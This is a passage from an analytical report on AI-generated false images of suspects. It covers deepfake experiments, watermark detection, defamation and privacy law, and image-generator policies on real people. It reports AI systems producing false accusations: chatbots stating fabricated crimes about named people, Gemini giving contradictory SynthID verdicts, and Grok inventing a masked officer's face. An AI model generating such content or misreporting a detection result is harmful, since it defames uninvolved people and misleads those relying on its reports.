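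This is probably the best evidence on false depictions of an accused person, but it has a weakness that Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. John Carter does not exist, and the video was almost all that participants knew about him. Some may have thought the question was about a story and answered that its character took the bribe. Their written explanations gave no sign of such confusion, but people do not always explain their reasoning fully. The groups were also small, with as few as 34 people.

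Spearing and colleagues ran two experiments with much larger samples, each of 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver. This scenario more closely resembles the harm to an uninvolved person, because Whittaker never appears in the video and is harmed by an accusation.

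Again, a warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt but left them well above those of people who had not seen the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions and a history of seeking publicity. Even together, the warning and this information reduced the video's effect only by about half. However, the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", so it was not entirely unreasonable for participants to remain a little suspicious of Whittaker.

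All five experiments used video with speech and showed the warning before the video. The images of suspects in this report are mostly stills, and corrections usually reach people after they have seen the image. A still carries less information than a video of a confession, so its caption may cause much of the damage. Applying the results to a fake mugshot is therefore an inference.

Warnings can also reduce trust in genuine images. In the bribery experiment, the general reminder that deepfakes exist did not make people more likely to think a video was fake, but it lowered the guilt rating for the genuine confession from 2.18 to 1.49. Falsely labelling the genuine video as a deepfake also made people less likely to rely on it. A guilty person could exploit this distrust by claiming that real footage is AI-made, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore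 advise against general warnings and suggest that platforms consider removing harmful deepfakes instead of only labelling them.

### The case for corrections

A correction may be well worth making even if some harm remains. PolitiFact and Lead Stories had debunked the Grove rumour by 8 January, the day after the shooting. On the same day, the *Star Tribune* identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem and Vice President JD Vance had said a car dragged the agent in June, and court records of such an incident named Ross. Homeland Security refused to confirm the name, Tuquero reported.

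If the theory about gaps is right, this was the best kind of correction, because it both said that Grove was innocent and supplied the name that people were looking for. Police could call the fake Tongyeong picture false, but they could not offer the killer's real face in its place.

Spearing and colleagues also note that in earlier research, corrections often completely repaired people's impressions of a person. Those studies typically used several general descriptions of someone's behaviour, while theirs used one concrete allegation about a particular event. This difference is discouraging for someone a picture links to a specific crime, but perhaps less so for someone it only makes look foolish.

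The most hopeful result comes from *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), which tested homemade deepfakes of politicians on 443 people. The videos created false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut voting intentions by up to 20%, though they were not consistently more effective than text. In a follow-up with 300 people, the videos had no lasting measurable effect on beliefs or memories after participants were told the truth. Victims online cannot expect such a thorough correction, since in the study the people who made the fakes explained them to everyone who saw them.

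News fact-checks seem to work less well. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a newer study in which standard fact-checks did not fully repair politicians' reputations.

A correction may also change the accusation without ending it. After news organisations had identified Ross, people accused the *Star Tribune* of covering up the truth. Hillis reported that a crime-news account with more than 155,000 followers on X held Steve Grove and his newspaper responsible for the shooting. Critics could make these accusations without believing that Grove had fired the gun. The Missouri shopkeeper had no such public role, so a correction was more likely to end his connection with the case, at least among people who saw it, but none of the reports shows how many did.

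### Labels, metadata and watermarks

Fact-checkers usually assess a picture after it has spread. Provenance signals, which record where a file came from or whether software changed it, could in principle reach viewers at the same time as the picture. The main ones are visible labels, embedded metadata and invisible watermarks.

A visible label, meaning text or a logo that viewers can read, works only if it stays with the image and people notice it. In South Korea, police arrested a man in his thirties who had made fake police body-camera videos. He disclosed in his channel's description that they were AI-made, but he put no notice on the individual videos and removed the watermarks that would have identified them as AI-made, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not a Police Bodycam?"... Man in His 30s Arrested*. The clips spread to Instagram, TikTok and Facebook and drew more than 30 million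 views, many presumably from people who never saw the description.

Labels have limited effects even when people notice them. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), cited by Clark and Lewandowsky, found that labelling online content as AI-generated made people believe it less but hardly changed whether they said they would engage with it. Labelling some false posts may also make the unlabelled ones seem true.

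Embedded metadata is information stored in the image file, such as the camera model, the date or the editing software. It is easily lost. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* advises people to check the original file and not a screenshot, because a screenshot is a new file with its own metadata. Particle.news' *DHS Confirms AI Video Use as White House Post Highlights Gaps*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that platforms can strip labels based on metadata or fail to display them, and that Adobe's system applies such labels mainly to fully AI-generated content. A real arrest photograph with a changed expression could therefore go unlabelled.

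An invisible watermark is a pattern that the generator embeds in an image and that a matching detector can find. Google's version, SynthID, is supposed to survive cropping and compression, so a copy saved from social media should still carry it. SynthID has helped fact-checkers expose fakes, including a picture of Nicolás Maduro under arrest.

A watermark is strong evidence that AI made or changed a picture, but failing to find one proves little, because the maker may have used a different program. As of July 2026, Google's chatbot Gemini could recognise only the marks from Google's own tools, although other companies had begun to use Google's SynthID watermark. Schenk (2026) explained in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results In Same Chat* that checking a ChatGPT picture required OpenAI's separate detector.

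### Three readings of one photograph

A person checking an image may also get the wrong answer from a detection tool, as the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong that the White House posted in January 2026 shows. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes what happened when its journalists followed Google's instructions and asked Gemini to look for SynthID.

Journalists at The Intercept uploaded three images to Gemini, which were the picture from the White House's X account, a cropped copy of it, and the photograph that Noem had posted earlier. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably made or changed the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on that answer. A few hours later, Google said it could not reproduce the result, so the journalists tried again. This time Gemini called the White House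 picture authentic, described the weeping woman as stoic, and did not mention SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content. In a third test, less than an hour after that, it answered that SynthID showed the image was not made with Google's AI, though another company's tool might have been involved.

Google never explained the difference, which was harder to investigate because the journalists had not saved the exact wording of their first question. Nobody outside Google could tell whether the first test had detected a nonexistent watermark or the third had missed a real one. The Intercept updated the headline and text of its original story two days later.

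In July, Schenk found a separate fault in Gemini. When he uploaded a real photograph and then an AI-generated one in the same chat, Gemini gave the second the same verdict as the first. The same happened in the reverse order and with videos. Google told him on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and his own tests showed the same. This fault does not seem to explain the January results, because Gemini had distinguished between files in the same chat in its first answer, and its later answers changed.

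Both episodes may show a weakness in the chatbot more than in the watermark. Gemini can misreport a correct detector result, or answer without using the detector. Anyone checking a picture of a suspect this way should start a new chat for each file, keep the question and the answer, and run the test more than once. Repeating the test exposes inconsistent answers, but it cannot correct an answer that is wrong every time.

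Noem had posted the original photograph and the White House admitted altering it, so proving the alteration did not depend on SynthID. For an altered photograph, the original is better evidence than any watermark, and viewers can judge it for themselves. An AI-unmasked face has no such original for comparison. The masked frame shows that somebody invented the rest of the face, but only identifying the person can show how inaccurate it is.

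## What the law offers people who are falsely depicted

Corrections do not undo all the damage, so a person falsely depicted in an AI image may sue for money or for an order to take the picture down. Because Congress has passed no law aimed at false pictures of suspects, most claims in the United States would rest on torts, civil wrongs for which one person can sue another. Nearly all of these torts are much older than image generators.

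### Defamation

Defamation is the publication of a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) listed five elements: the statement is defamatory, the defendant published it to somebody else, it refers to the plaintiff, the recipient understands its defamatory character, and it causes injury. Other states' lists are similar. If the subject is of public concern, the First Amendment generally also requires the plaintiff to prove that the statement is false and that the defendant was at fault. A private person must show at least negligence, while a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

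The Steve Grove rumour and the White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong run into trouble at different elements.

| Element | Invented face captioned "Steve Grove" | Altered photograph of Levy Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Clear, since neither man was the agent | The tears are false, but the arrest is real |
| Reference to the plaintiff | Only through the caption or the comments | Clear |
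| Harm to reputation | Likely, since the posts accuse him of an unlawful killing | Doubtful, since crying is not disgraceful |
| Fault | Hard to show against people who believed the picture | Easy to show, since whoever edited it knew |

Grok's picture of the masked immigration officer did not include a name. The person who asked for it meant the officer, so a stranger who happened to look like the result would struggle to show that it referred to him. The English High Court considered a similar problem in *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), after a newspaper ran an advertisement for a pornographic website with a photograph of a model who closely resembled the claimant. English law had long held publishers liable for accidentally naming the wrong person, but the judge refused to extend that rule to lookalikes, because no publisher can check who else resembles a photograph. An invented face is different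 because it is not a real person's, and whoever publishes it as a real man's face could have known that. The judge's objection still applies, however, because publishers cannot check who resembles an invented face either.

The caption removes this obstacle if readers would reasonably take it to mean the plaintiff. A post that gave only a common name might not refer to any particular person. The Missouri shopkeeper had both the name and a resemblance to the picture, and people accused him on his own business page. Posts described the newspaper publisher by his job, so he did not need a resemblance. The accusation was also serious enough to be defamatory. According to Tuquero, one Facebook post with the invented face asked for help identifying the man "in connection with the execution of a woman". The accusation could be defamatory even though some Americans thought the agent had acted lawfully,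 because a statement can be defamatory if it lowers a person in the eyes of a substantial and respectable part of the community.

Fault is harder to prove. A court would probably treat the shopkeeper as a private person, so he would need to prove only negligence, and posting a man's name beside a chatbot's guess without checking looks careless. A newspaper publisher is more likely to count as a public figure, who must prove that the poster knew the claim was false or was reckless about its truth. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, and someone who sincerely believed that Grok could see through a mask had no such doubts. Missouri also requires proof of actual harm to reputation, even for accusations of crime, under *Kenney v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2003). Evidence that a customer stopped coming to the shop would help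 the shopkeeper more than the loss of his Facebook account, which Meta may have removed for reasons unrelated to his reputation.

Many people repeated the name, and traditionally anyone who repeats a libel is as liable as the person who started it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) changes this online by protecting both providers and users of internet services from being treated as the publisher of somebody else's information. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article. Someone who only reposted an accusation against Grove is therefore probably immune, while someone who typed "this is Steve Grove" is responsible for those words. The shopkeeper would have to find the people who wrote the accusation themselves one by one. Where posters are anonymous, courts in some states require evidence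 for the claim before they order a platform to identify anyone, as Delaware's Supreme Court did in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005).

The altered photograph has the reverse problem. Under *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), small inaccuracies do not matter if the gist of a statement is true, and the gist here was that federal agents had arrested Levy Armstrong. Her lawyers could answer that the gist of the picture was that she broke down crying, which never happened. They would then have to explain why a false picture of her crying harms her reputation, and the suggestion of weakness or guilt is thin support for that. She has a stronger claim over the caption. "Far-left agitator" is an opinion that nobody could prove false, but "orchestrating church riots" is close to an allegation of fact, and the indictment does not charge her with rioting.

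Satire is a defence when no reasonable person would take the material as fact. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a preacher for that reason. The same rule would protect a cartoon of the scene in the White House's picture, but the picture itself passed for a photograph, so calling it a meme afterwards should not protect it.

A fake image of an arrest gives some people a stronger defamation claim than an image altered to show tears. The pictures of Dezi Freeman's son in custody amounted to a false statement that police had arrested him. The picture of the Tate brothers in handcuffs was close to the truth, since they were in detention. Freeman himself was a fugitive whom police had already accused of two murders, so a fake mugshot could do little more harm to his reputation, and defamation law does not protect the dead.

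### False light

The tort of false light is well suited to false depictions. The plaintiff must show that the defendant gave wide publicity to something that portrays her falsely, that a reasonable person would find the portrayal highly offensive, and that the defendant knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. The portrayal doesn't have to damage her reputation.

In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a jury's award to the family of a man killed in a bridge collapse. A newspaper reporter had described the widow's "mask of non-expression" as though he had seen her, but she had not been at home when he visited. An AI-generated image that gives a suspect an invented expression closely resembles this.

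However, many states, including Minnesota, do not recognise the tort of false light. In *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), Minnesota's Supreme Court accepted three other kinds of privacy claim but rejected false light because it overlaps with defamation and threatens free speech. A Missouri appeals court accepted false light in 2008, but people who honestly believed that Grove was the agent would lack the fault that the tort requires.

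### Rights over one's likeness

Most states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and appearance. It usually covers advertising and merchandise, not news or political comment, so a suspect shown in a fake mugshot usually lacks the good claim a celebrity would have if a company used their face to sell mattresses. Someone who runs a Facebook page of fake arrests may profit from the suspect's face through advertising revenue, but courts have generally not treated selling advertising space around a story as commercial use of the person in it.

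Some newer state laws go further. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's likeness law and made suppliers of some cloning tools liable. In 2025, Washington State made it a crime to knowingly distribute a realistic forged likeness as genuine in order to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate someone, or for another unlawful purpose. That offence could cover a fake mugshot posted to harass someone, but a page owner who only wants clicks may not have the required intent.

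The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove reported images within 48 hours. The act does not cover false images that aren't intimate, such as a clothed person shown in prison. Senator Ted Cruz, its sponsor, has called it the only major AI bill to become law in the current Congress, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

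The NO FAKES Act would reach further, but it is not law. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved it in June 2026. On 30 September its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, but Cruz objected, which blocked it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

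The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a property right in realistic computer-made replicas of their face and voice. A replica is an image in which the person never appeared, or one that materially alters the "fundamental character" of a real appearance. A fabricated mugshot clearly qualifies, and a calm face changed to a sobbing one arguably does. An "AI-generated" label would be no defence. Individuals who knowingly published a replica would owe at least 5,000 dollars for each work. Heirs would hold the right for ten years after a death, or longer if they kept using the likeness publicly, so a dead fugitive's family would have a claim that they lack under defamation law.

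The removal procedure may be the most useful part for people in the position of Freeman's son. After receiving a valid notice, a platform would have to take down the picture and any matching copies uploaded later. A page owner in another country could ignore a lawsuit more easily than a removal by Facebook.

The bill would do little for people harmed because an AI-generated picture of a suspect looks like them. It excuses anyone who publishes a replica whose resemblance to the plaintiff is "purely coincidental", if the plaintiff has not achieved public recognition or his likeness has no commercial value. The Missouri shopkeeper would probably lose on both grounds. The publisher of a large newspaper may be well known, but his face hardly has commercial value, so he would probably lose too. People who posted the picture could also argue that they thought it was genuine, because an individual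 is liable only if he knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it was an unauthorised replica.

### Whether the company that made the picture is liable

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that another person or company provided, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as a provider. X carried the Grove posts, but it has strong protection because its users wrote them. Grok, which belongs to the same corporate group, generated the invented face.

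A company could argue that its generator is a tool like photo-editing software, and that the user who uploads a frame and asks it to remove the mask is the author. The counterargument is that the program alone generated the chin, the detail that made the picture false. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases, argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. That seems the better reading of the statute's wording, though American courts have yet to settle the question. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss the Starbuck case.

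Losing that protection does not make a company liable, because the plaintiff must still prove every element of defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after a journalist received ChatGPT output stating that the host had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial. It found that the journalist had not believed the output, that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact, and that there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known it would probably be false.

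Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has so far got further. In October 2025 he sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including fabricated claims about sexual assault, a criminal record and a shooting. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and dropped the case. Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss his suit, assuming only for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss it.

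The ruling rests largely on Delaware's low threshold for letting a case proceed, which requires only that a claim be possible. Starbuck's evidence includes the chatbot's statements about itself, among them that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had engineered it to be biased. Google objected that he was calling the program a habitual liar and then asking the court to believe it. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias sensational but allowed the allegations to stand until the two sides exchange evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) focuses on the deliberate-bias theory.

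Starbuck's letters to Google may matter more in the long run. To prove actual malice by a company, a plaintiff must show that a responsible person there had it, and no such person is behind each sentence a program generates. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the statements he is suing over began on 14 August. If the letters identified the falsehoods and the responsible employees did nothing, he may be able to prove actual malice. Complaining in writing and keeping the answer could therefore help anyone whom a chatbot keeps linking to a crime.

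Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has clearer evidence of loss. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, though the government had never sued it. The company filed suit in March 2025. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, four of its officers also sued because Google's AI summaries had named them, and the case then moved to federal court. The plaintiffs allege that none of the websites Google cited had reported such a lawsuit. If that is right, the accusation originated with Google's software, and Google could not blame another publisher for it.

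*German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) describes an injunction from the Munich Regional Court over Google's AI summaries, which had linked two Munich publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. PPC Land reported that the software had drawn on several sources and arranged them under headings that no single source contained. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, writing for DW, the judges rejected that argument, which is close to the one that helped OpenAI in Georgia. The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

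All of these cases concern text that named the plaintiff. A picture generator usually supplies only a face, and users add the name, so the company can say that its output made no statement about Grove. That argument would be weaker if the chatbot named the man when a user asked who he was. Other elements are easier to prove with images. Starbuck may struggle to find people who saw the text about him, but a viral picture leaves public evidence that people saw it, and it often circulates without any warning that the chatbot showed the first user.

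### When a government publishes the picture

The Supreme Court considered a false police notice long before AI, in *Paul v. Davis* (1976). In December 1972, police chiefs in the Louisville, Kentucky, area sent about 800 merchants a flyer with the names and photographs of "active shoplifters". One of them was Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer whom police had arrested for shoplifting the year before. He had pleaded not guilty, and no court had decided the charge when the flyer went out. A judge dismissed it soon afterward. Davis's employer warned him not to get into such a situation again.

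Davis argued that the police had taken away his good name without due process. The Court held that damage to reputation alone does not deprive a person of the "liberty" or "property" that the Constitution protects. Later courts have required a "plus", meaning that the official's statement must come with the loss of some legal right or status, such as a government job. A police force that posts the wrong face will seldom cause such a loss directly. A man fired because he resembled the picture would probably still lose his case, since his employer made that decision.

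In Paul v. Davis, the Supreme Court assumed that Davis could sue for defamation under state law. Government immunity now often blocks such suits. Utah, for example, keeps its immunity for injuries that arise from libel or slander, so a man who resembled the Grok picture that the Washington County sheriff's office posted could expect to lose a defamation suit against the office.

Federal officials have even more protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many wrongs but excludes claims arising out of libel and slander. A separate statute substitutes the United States for any employee who acted within the scope of the job, which presumably includes running an official account. Together, these rules mean that Levy Armstrong cannot sue the staff member, because the government takes their place, and cannot sue the government, because the claim is for libel. Courts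 have tended to exclude false light claims about the same statement too. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep accurate records about people, but courts have held that it does not cover the president's own office. The NO FAKES Act would not help either, because the bill does not clearly waive the government's immunity. Her realistic remedies are in her criminal case, where a judge can protect the fairness of the trial.

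Some states limit when police can publish booking photographs. Since 2021, Utah has generally kept them private until conviction, with exceptions for fugitives and dangerous people. California bars police from posting them on social media for most non-violent arrests. Minnesota treats them as public, so fact-checkers could get the genuine mugshot of the woman who resembled Jennifer Lopez.

These laws deal with photographs that officers take at the jail. It is uncertain whether they cover a picture that software made from such a photograph, as in League City, and they plainly do not cover a face made from a security camera frame or a sketch. Keeping booking photographs secret can also help forgers, since a fake mugshot is easiest to expose when the real one is available. A better rule would forbid police to alter any booking photograph they release.

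### Disclosure and data protection in Europe

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Satirical and artistic works need only a disclosure that does not spoil them. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

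Two exceptions narrow the labelling duty considerably. It does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which would excuse many of the users who asked Grok to unmask the officer. It also does not apply where the law authorises the use of a deepfake to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Police could rely on that exception for an enhanced picture of a suspect, although they could still label it. The duty may also not cover an invented face, because it resembles an existing person only by accident. Even when people comply, the false image stays in circulation, and the label removes only part of its effect.

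The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and people can demand that whoever controls inaccurate data about them correct or erase it. Under Article 10, private bodies may process data on criminal convictions and offences only where the law specifically authorises it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that this rule covers information about criminal proceedings even if no court has established the offence. Publishing a named person's fake mugshot on a Facebook page is hard to reconcile with either rule. The page's owner could hardly claim the exemption for household activity, which does not cover material that anyone on the internet can see. Journalists have separate exemptions, which each country defines.

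In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held an online marketplace responsible as a data controller for an anonymous advertisement that used a woman's photographs to present her falsely as offering sexual services. The case concerned data about a person's sex life, so it remains open whether the court's reasoning extends to false accusations of crime or to social networks. If it does, European victims could bring claims against the platform, while Section 230 would be an obstacle to similar claims in the United States.

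A separate law, Directive (EU) 2016/680, applies to police. It requires them to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments, and to take reasonable steps not to transmit inaccurate data. A generated face is neither an observed fact nor an officer's assessment. A force that published one as an image of the suspect would find it hard to defend as accurate.

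In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a right over one's own appearance and voice to the copyright act, planned to take effect on 31 March 2026. The right would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of them published without their consent, except for parody and satire. Like the NO FAKES Act, the proposal suits fabricated scenes of a recognisable person much better than invented faces that happen to resemble someone.

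### South Korea's escaped wolf

South Korean police have treated a false image as an obstruction of a search. A young wolf named Neukgu dug his way out of a zoo in Daejeon on 8 April 2026, and hundreds of firefighters, police officers and soldiers looked for him. The city government and major news outlets shared a picture of him trotting through an intersection, which turned out to be AI-generated. Police arrested a man in his forties for obstructing official duties by deception, and he said he had done it "just for fun", according to The Star's *Man nabbed for spreading AI image of escaped wolf*.

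Police said the image had delayed the wolf's capture by as many as nine days, but the wolf was free for only nine days in all, so the true delay must have been shorter. The offence does not require a victim whom the picture depicts, so it is one of the few that can apply when a portrait shows the wrong face. Someone who knowingly invented a killer's face and sent detectives looking for it could face the same charge, though no reports suggest that the fake portrait in the Tongyeong murder case diverted detectives. The charge also protects only officials, so it would not help migrant workers whom that portrait brought under suspicion. Defamation law rarely helps unnamed members of a large group either.

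### Free-speech objections to wider rules

These gaps make wider rules attractive, but such rules could also suppress lawful speech. *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026) reports that EFF signed a letter opposing the bill in its current form because it would make satire, commentary and other lawful speech easier to suppress. Cruz asked whether the bill might cover satire like *The Onion*'s or the AI pictures that President Trump regularly shares.

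Blackburn replied that the bill targets scams that would be illegal offline and does not threaten free speech. The bill exempts news reports in which the replica is relevant, as well as genuine commentary, criticism, satire and parody. If a platform removes a post, the person who posted it could send a counter-notice, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents a post as unlawful would owe at least 25,000 dollars for each notice. Senator Chris Coons, a co-sponsor, cited hearings and a committee vote as evidence that the bill was ready.

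The exclusions would work better in court than on a platform. A company avoids liability by removing a picture on request and risks being wrong if it decides for itself whether the picture is satire, so it has a reason to remove first. To contest a removal, a user must file a counter-notice with a notarised signature, contact details and consent to be sued, which an anonymous critic may not want to give. Restoration takes at least 14 days, by which time news coverage has usually moved to other stories. The duty to remove matching copies could also lead platforms to take down a fact-checker's post that reproduces the fake to expose it.

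The First Amendment also limits legal remedies for false depictions. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and no majority accepted the view that false statements lack protection simply because they are false. A federal judge blocked California's law on deceptive election deepfakes in 2024 and struck it down the next year. Defenders of regulation can answer that defamation and fraud have always been punishable because they combine a falsehood with fault and harm.

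A law limited in the same way would have a better chance in court than a general property right in faces. It could cover realistic pictures that falsely show an identifiable person under arrest, in custody or confessing, when the publisher presents them as genuine while knowing they are fake, or leaves them up after finding out. It would not cover satire that nobody would believe. It would also exclude nearly everyone who shared the Grove picture in good faith, but a rule strict enough to reach them would make people afraid to repost genuine appeals for help finding a suspect.

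## What image-generation companies allow for real people

Legal remedies mostly come after a picture has spread, but an image-generation company can refuse to make it. Companies set limits in their terms of use, which bind users, and try to apply them with filters. OpenAI, Google, xAI, Midjourney, Meta, Adobe and Black Forest Labs all restrict pictures of real people. None of the rules discussed below mentions pictures of people suspected of crimes.

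### How OpenAI came to allow public figures

OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL-E, had technical blocks meant to prevent any picture of a public figure. The company dropped that approach on 25 March 2025, when it built a new generator into ChatGPT. It explained the change in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a document on the new model's risks and safeguards. Users could now make pictures of adult public figures, subject to OpenAI's other rules, such as those on violence, hate and erotic content. Public figures who objected could opt out. OpenAI said it made the change to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

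Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, argued in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that employees of an AI laboratory should not decide what other people may create. She also argued that broad refusals prevent useful pictures from being made, a loss nobody sees. The company did not want to judge which public figures were "important enough" to protect, so it let anyone its models could depict opt out of being depicted.

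An opt-out list is useful for an actor or a senator, whom the software can draw from a name alone, but it does little for someone like Steven Grove, the Missouri shopkeeper whom strangers mistook for an immigration officer. The picture that led to the mistake was made from a video frame, and nobody had asked for a picture of Grove. A fugitive is also unlikely to send OpenAI an opt-out request.

### Consent, authenticity and police approval

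OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (last updated 22 July 2025) told users not to edit images of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this would forbid sharpening a security camera frame of a suspect, but also brightening a holiday photograph with strangers in the background.

OpenAI's general rules are narrower. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid defamation, harassment, impersonation and using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A fake mugshot of a named man plainly breaks these rules. An enhanced photograph is harder to judge, because if the software has invented the wrong face, the picture may not be the suspect's likeness. Someone who labels the picture as AI-made could also argue that it confuses nobody.

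An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required the company's review and approval for national security and intelligence purposes. The November version adds law enforcement, and OpenAI may attach written terms to each approval. Police in Goodyear, Arizona, who use ChatGPT to turn sketches into lifelike faces, would now need that approval to continue.

The approval rule covers police but hardly affects members of the public who sharpen a suspect's picture at home. Stricter checks on police make sense because police can arrest the wrong person. But many of the invented faces that have misled the public, including those of the masked officer in Minneapolis, came from people with no connection to any police force.

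### Stricter rules for video, now mostly history

OpenAI was more cautious with Sora, its video generator. When it released Sora 2 in autumn 2025, it restricted uploads of photorealistic images of people, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. Living people had to opt in before others could use their face or voice. Users still made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in, and he complained. In October, Cranston, OpenAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies issued a joint statement on better protection, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

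According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026), by March 2026 Sora 2 users could upload pictures of other people if they first attested that those people had consented. People who registered their own likeness could choose who used it, withdraw permission and delete videos. Attestation gave much weaker protection, since someone willing to fake an arrest would also lie about having consent. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, criticised OpenAI for releasing Sora before strengthening its safeguards.

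OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI's most detailed consent rules ended with the product. Some other video companies still ask for consent. Luma AI's *Content Policy* allows users to upload only pictures of themselves or of people, including public figures, who have given explicit, informed consent.

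### Grok after January 2026

Grok's developer, xAI, changed its rules because people were using Grok on X in early January 2026 to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. One report put the rate at 6,700 images an hour, according to TechSpot (2026). X first limited some requests to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" for any user, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal.

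A week earlier, users had asked Grok to unmask the officer who shot Renee Good. The new restriction concerned clothing in images, so it did not cover such requests, sharpened faces, invented arrests or fake tears. The only change that affected these uses was that X now limited image creation and editing through the Grok account to subscribers.

xAI's policy (2025), effective 2 January 2025, prohibited users from violating a person's privacy or right of publicity, defaming anyone or misleading people about the source of an image. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that the policy explicitly banned undressing real people by 12 July 2026.

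The company now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. The version that took effect on 14 August bars users from deceptively impersonating a real person, depicting someone in a defamatory manner, or portraying them "in a false light" (SpaceXSI, 2026). Minnesota's courts rejected the tort of false light, but the contract term applies to users regardless of local tort law. The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong fits the phrase very well.

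The August policy does less about invented faces. A person who asks Grok to remove a mask usually wants to see the true face, not to defame or impersonate anybody. The policy also bars users from fabricating or materially misrepresenting evidence, which could apply to someone who sends detectives a generated face and presents it as a photograph. That rule is hard to apply to the Utah sheriff's office, which seems to have believed that Grok's picture was a clearer view of the suspect in the Charlie Kirk case.

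### Google, Midjourney, Meta, Adobe and Black Forest Labs

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, prohibits impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harm. A police force could appeal to the public benefit exception. Google's help page on enforcement is broader, and lists using someone's image without their consent among the signs of misuse.

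Midjourney's undated *Community Guidelines* prohibit making pictures of real people, famous or not, that could be used to bully, defame or hurt them. A separate warning repeats this rule for Midjourney's Editor, a tool for changing existing images. Because the rule depends on how a picture could be used, it covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate fakes. Users also may not deceive people with images or mislead them about where an image came from.

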